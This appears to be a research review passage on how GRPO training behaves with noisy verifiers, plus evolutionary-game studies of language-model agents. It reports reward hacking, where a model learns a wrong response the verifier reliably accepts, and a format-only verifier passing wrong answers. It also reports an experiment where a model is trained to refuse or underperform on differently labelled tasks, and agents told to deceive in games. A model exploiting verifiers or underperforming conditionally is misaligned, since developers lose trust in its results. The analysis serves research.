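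The table gives the time, in units of 1/α, needed to reduce wrong answers from 50 percent. The imperfect verifier misjudges 10 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of wrong ones.

| Equation | Verifier | Time to 1% wrong | Time to 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Perfect | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Replicator | Imperfect | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| GRPO | Perfect | 20 | 63 |
| GRPO | Imperfect | 46 | 388 |

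Rad and colleagues conclude that a noisy verifier changes the rate of learning but not its outcome, and estimate that training takes about twice as long if TPR − FPR is 0.5. In the table, however, the slowdown varies with the target. The imperfect verifier makes GRPO 2.3 times slower to reach 1 percent and 6 times slower to reach 0.1 percent.

### The threshold and the coding test

Every factor in the equation except TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of this difference determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts correct responses at a higher rate than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate. If the two rates are equal, the expected change is zero.

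Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates and did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The last column shows the initial speed that the equation predicts for a problem with this average success rate, relative to the speed with a perfect verifier.

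| FPR | Correct responses rejected | TPR − FPR | Accuracy after training | Predicted initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −0.07 |

The threshold matches the equation's prediction, but the speeds fit less well, especially in the last row. If every problem had the average success rate, with one correct and one wrong answer, the predicted collapse from 12.8 to 0.16 percent would take nearly 2,000 times as long as the improvement in the first row. Both happened within the same 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write overlong responses, which the training program cuts off and gives a reward of zero, lowering TPR further. Shared weights could also contribute, because one harmful change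 to them can ruin the answers to every problem at once.

The two runs with a difference of 0.3 also need a different explanation from the paper's. The run without false positives did better, and the early speeds explain this better than the predicted rates of decay do. At the start most responses are wrong, so false positives add a lot of variance to the rewards, which slows learning because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues say that the result supports their predicted rates, but those rates favour the run without false negatives and apply only when few wrong answers are left.

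None of the runs with a positive difference reached the accuracy obtained with a perfect verifier. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction but does not show whether noisy training would eventually reach that accuracy.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Random flips are the mildest kind of verifier error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

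An FPR averaged over all wrong responses can hide a single wrong response that the verifier reliably accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct responses and rejects every wrong response except one, which it always accepts. If that response starts with a probability of 0.1 percent and half of all responses are wrong, the FPR is only 0.002, so the difference between the true and false positive rates is almost 0.9 and the equation predicts success. But the exploitable response has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for correct responses, so in the mean dynamics it eventually takes over. The extra probability factor delays this, perhaps beyond the end of training. Predicting the takeover requires treating each recurring kind of response as a separate type.

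Error rates also change during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. Its FPR therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With the same rise, a verifier that accepted 80 percent of correct responses would have crossed the threshold.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on unit tests that let some wrong programs through without artificial flips. Correct programs still passed more often than wrong ones, so the equation predicts that the share of wrong programs will decline. As predicted, that share did not grow in any of the three model families, but it declined in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even when the researchers trained for twice as long. This may be partly because the tests' errors were concentrated on particular tasks,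 where the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs could be much smaller than average.

A developer can estimate the difference by judging responses by hand. With 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, the estimate's standard error is at most 0.05. The estimate is worth repeating at several checkpoints, with a separate look at any kind of accepted response that is becoming more common.

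### Noisy verifiers at a smaller scale

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. With exact verdicts, accuracy rose from 18.3 to 44.4 percent. When Hou flipped 10 percent of the verdicts, two runs kept 91 and 106 percent of this gain. With 30 percent flipped, two runs kept 61 and 83 percent, but these were measured earlier in training and on a different set of problems.

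Hou's explanation is that flips shrink and shift the expected rewards, and that normalising the rewards removes both effects with help from Adam. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The formula of Rad and colleagues doesn't fully support this explanation, because flips shrink the difference in reward without shrinking the standard deviation by the same proportion. At 18.3 percent accuracy, 10 percent flips would still reduce the difference in advantage by 28 percent. Adam may compensate for this, or the runs may have been close enough to their final accuracy that a slower start didn't matter.

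Hou also tried a verifier that checked only format. Two runs reached 26.0 and 22.5 percent accuracy, while the share of well-formatted responses rose to 97 percent. Before training, this verifier accepted every correct response and 93 percent of the wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates was therefore 0.07, for which the equation predicts slow but complete learning. But once nearly all wrong responses have the right format, the difference is close to zero and the verifier provides little training signal.

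### Common answers win and absent ones stay absent

As in softmax policy gradient, the extra probability factor favours the most common of several equally good responses. If yᵢ is the share of response i among the correct responses, Rad and colleagues find that

dyᵢ/dt = κyᵢ(yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²),

where κ is positive whenever TPR exceeds FPR. This is a replicator equation in which a response's payoff is its own popularity. Suppose there is one wrong response, with probability 0.5, and two correct ones that make up 60 and 40 percent of the correct responses. By the time wrong responses have fallen to 1 percent, the more common correct one makes up 83 percent of the correct responses, and at 0.1 percent wrong it makes up 93 percent. Among wrong responses the opposite happens. The model samples the most common ones most often, lowers them fastest, and ends up with an even spread.

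If every response is wrong, p is 1 and doesn't change under the equation. Rad and colleagues infer that GRPO can strengthen solutions the model already produces but cannot create new ones. In practice, a very small probability of a correct response has nearly the same effect as zero. With one of Hou's prompts, which gave no examples, OLMo-2 answered 0.08 percent of problems correctly. At that rate, a group of eight responses has a 99.4 percent chance of containing no correct one, so the model could learn from about 40 groups in a run of 6,400. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3 percent, and the model could then learn from 80 percent of groups.

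The limit is not absolute, however. Starting accuracy was 0.23 percent when the prompt contained only the question. One run reached 8.9 percent by learning the answer format and then some arithmetic, while the other reached only 1.3 percent. A format learned on one problem helps with all the others, so an answer that the model almost never gives to one prompt can become common through training on different prompts. The equation omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

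### Selection among conditional policies

Choosing larger types is one way to include such effects. Barzdukas and colleagues consider a model that behaves like a mixture of several policies, each of which specifies what to do on every kind of task. If the policies are fixed and training changes only their softmax weights, the policies with the highest reward on the training tasks eventually receive all the probability. The policies' behavior on other tasks does not affect the result.

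To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues built a mixture of two policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They labelled each multiple-choice question A or B. One policy, called Alice, answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other, called Bob, did the reverse. After supervised training on 1,500 example responses, the model started about half its responses as Alice and half as Bob. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made Alice's share approach 100 percent, while training on B selected Bob instead. Averaged over five runs, training on A raised accuracy from 40 to 63 percent on A and reduced it from 40 percent to zero on B, although the questions differed only in their labels.

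The model could still answer, since Bob's answers were as good as Alice's. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In another experiment, training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on them but left the model underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

This is the best case for extending the selection picture to neural networks, because the predicted policy comes to dominate even though the policies share weights. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the policies in and made each one output its name. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which conditional policies exist, whether they stay fixed during training, or whether a mixture of policies describes the model well.

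### What the derivation leaves out

The equation for wrong answers omits shared weights, which cause interference between prompts as they do between states, and several other parts of practical training. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives the usual full objective, which adds clipping and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model that training started from.

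Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can change the probability of each token (a piece of text). Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't affect the mean dynamics if steps are small and each update uses fresh responses. But many programs reuse a batch for several updates. When Hou made 32 successive updates from each batch, runs with clipping did as well as runs on fresh data, while runs without clipping lost between 3.5 and 6.3 percentage points.

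The penalty changes the outcome as well as the speed. Rad and colleagues add the term

−βp(1 − p)[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(s/(1 − s))],

where s is the reference model's share of wrong answers and β is the strength of the penalty. It works like the entropy term in Q-learning, but pulls the policy towards the reference model instead of an even mixture. If s is 0.5 and β is a tenth of the step size, wrong answers settle at about 7 percent with a perfect verifier and 11 percent with one that errs 10 percent of the time. With a penalty, therefore, verifier noise does affect the fate of training. Some developers periodically move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does so to keep long training runs stable, much as regularized Nash dynamics moves its reference policy.

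*Scaling Up RL* also chooses prompts dynamically during training, so the average error rate can change with the mix of problems even if the model's answers to each problem stay the same.

A good fit to a reward curve is weak evidence that the omissions don't matter, because different theories can each produce a smooth rising curve. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and Singhal, 2026) models the same algorithm as a damped oscillator, like a spring that gradually comes to rest. Its formula explains at least 91 percent of the variance in training reward for three models. An oscillator can overshoot its final value, which the equation of Rad and colleagues does not allow for a single prompt with a fixed verifier.

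The equation is most useful for predicting the direction of training when verifier errors are close to random. Its predictions of training speed are unreliable, and it can completely miss side effects on other prompts. A proper test would need to track the share of each kind of response to individual prompts, including prompts left out of training.

### Learning during a conversation

In a repeated game, a language model can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, because its input includes the record of earlier rounds. Researchers fit learning models to its choices to find out what rule it follows.

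In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) collected 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors between four language models and 15 simple programs. They then used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites computer programs and keeps the best, to search for short programs that predicted each model's next move. The programs it found predicted better than a version of experience-weighted attraction, a standard rule that combines reinforcement with beliefs about the opponent.

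All the best programs had two parts. One moved the values of actions towards recent average rewards, much like Q-learning. The other counted the opponent's past moves to predict the next one. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash kept counts that depended on one previous move, and the program for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table of counts. The program for human players kept only overall frequencies. This difference may explain why the three models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about the models, since a program can predict choices without working the way the model does.

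*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a best fit can be misleading. Language models played the employee in a 150-round inspection game, choosing whether to work while an algorithm playing the employer chose whether to inspect. Reinforcement learning fitted the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with ordinary prompts better than the other candidate rules did. But when the researchers had the fitted rule play the game by itself, it behaved quite differently from the models.

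| Model | Share of rounds in which it worked | Share when the fitted rule plays |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 59% |

Both models nearly always repeated the same choice. A rule given the real history can predict such play one round ahead without capturing why the repetition continues. When Sohail and colleagues asked the models to predict the employer's action before choosing, rules based on beliefs about the opponent fitted best and mostly reproduced the behaviour. Without this prompting, the best-fitting rule for GPT-5 also accounted for how a player's own choices influence the opponent, although it underestimated how often the model switched.

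These results are evidence against applying the replicator equation directly to play within a conversation. An equation for the policy alone leaves out what the agent believes about its opponent, but two agents with the same current policy and different beliefs will respond differently. A better model would track the beliefs and values together, as the corrected model of Q-learning tracks the estimates. The fits also come from play against fixed algorithms, so a prediction for two language models playing each other would need a new test.

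Another test is to scale the payoffs, which changes only how fast solutions of the replicator equation move, not the paths they follow. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

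This alone would not rule out Q-learning, where larger payoffs have the same effect as a lower temperature. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, that effect always reduces cooperation, so it can't explain why some models cooperated more. Ten rounds also leave little time for learning. The results may mostly show that the numbers in the prompt change a model's initial strategy, which a learning equation would have to take as given.

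### Selection among fixed models

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers measured the payoffs that language-model agents earned against one another and put them into an evolutionary equation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used one model, Kimi-K2, and gave each agent one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so with deception where useful. The agents wrote programs that played for them. They could read their opponent's program and, after every ten rounds, rewrite their own.

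Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs for each pairing and applied the one-population replicator equation to the resulting table. In the Coin Game, where agents collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares.

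Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a Moran process, in which more successful agents in a small population replace others until only one type is left. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in response to three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents started with four of each type. The cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type won most often in the other two.

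In some cases, chance largely decided whether cooperative or neutral strategies won. For example, the ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the default prompt cooperated with each other at least 99 percent of the time. Selection worked more clearly against aggressive strategies. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, that type would have won 67 percent of runs without selection, but it won only 12 percent with these Claude strategies.

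Random mistakes removed most of this advantage. When 10 percent of actions were flipped, the aggressive Claude strategies won 60 percent of runs from the same starting point. The highest figure for any model was 77 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, only ten points above chance. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran evolutionary tournaments between language models and classic strategies, also found that Gemini exploited cooperative opponents more readily and that OpenAI's models were more forgiving.

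The evolutionary equation does not describe learning by a language model in any of these studies. The payoff table is fixed, each type keeps its instructions or strategies, and only the number of agents of each type changes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents adapted by rewriting their programs, but the table averages over that adaptation, and the equation treats the average as a constant. A cooperative population can therefore become deceptive under the equation only if deceptive agents replace cooperative ones, so such a shift is not evidence that a cooperative agent will learn to deceive.

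The direction of selection also depends on who copies whom. Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, where users copy one another's setups and newer models lead to worse outcomes for the group. The two studies differ in both population size and copying rule, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Forecasting from either study would require data on how people and companies choose models, including how much they are influenced by price, habit and other factors that the game's payoffs leave out.
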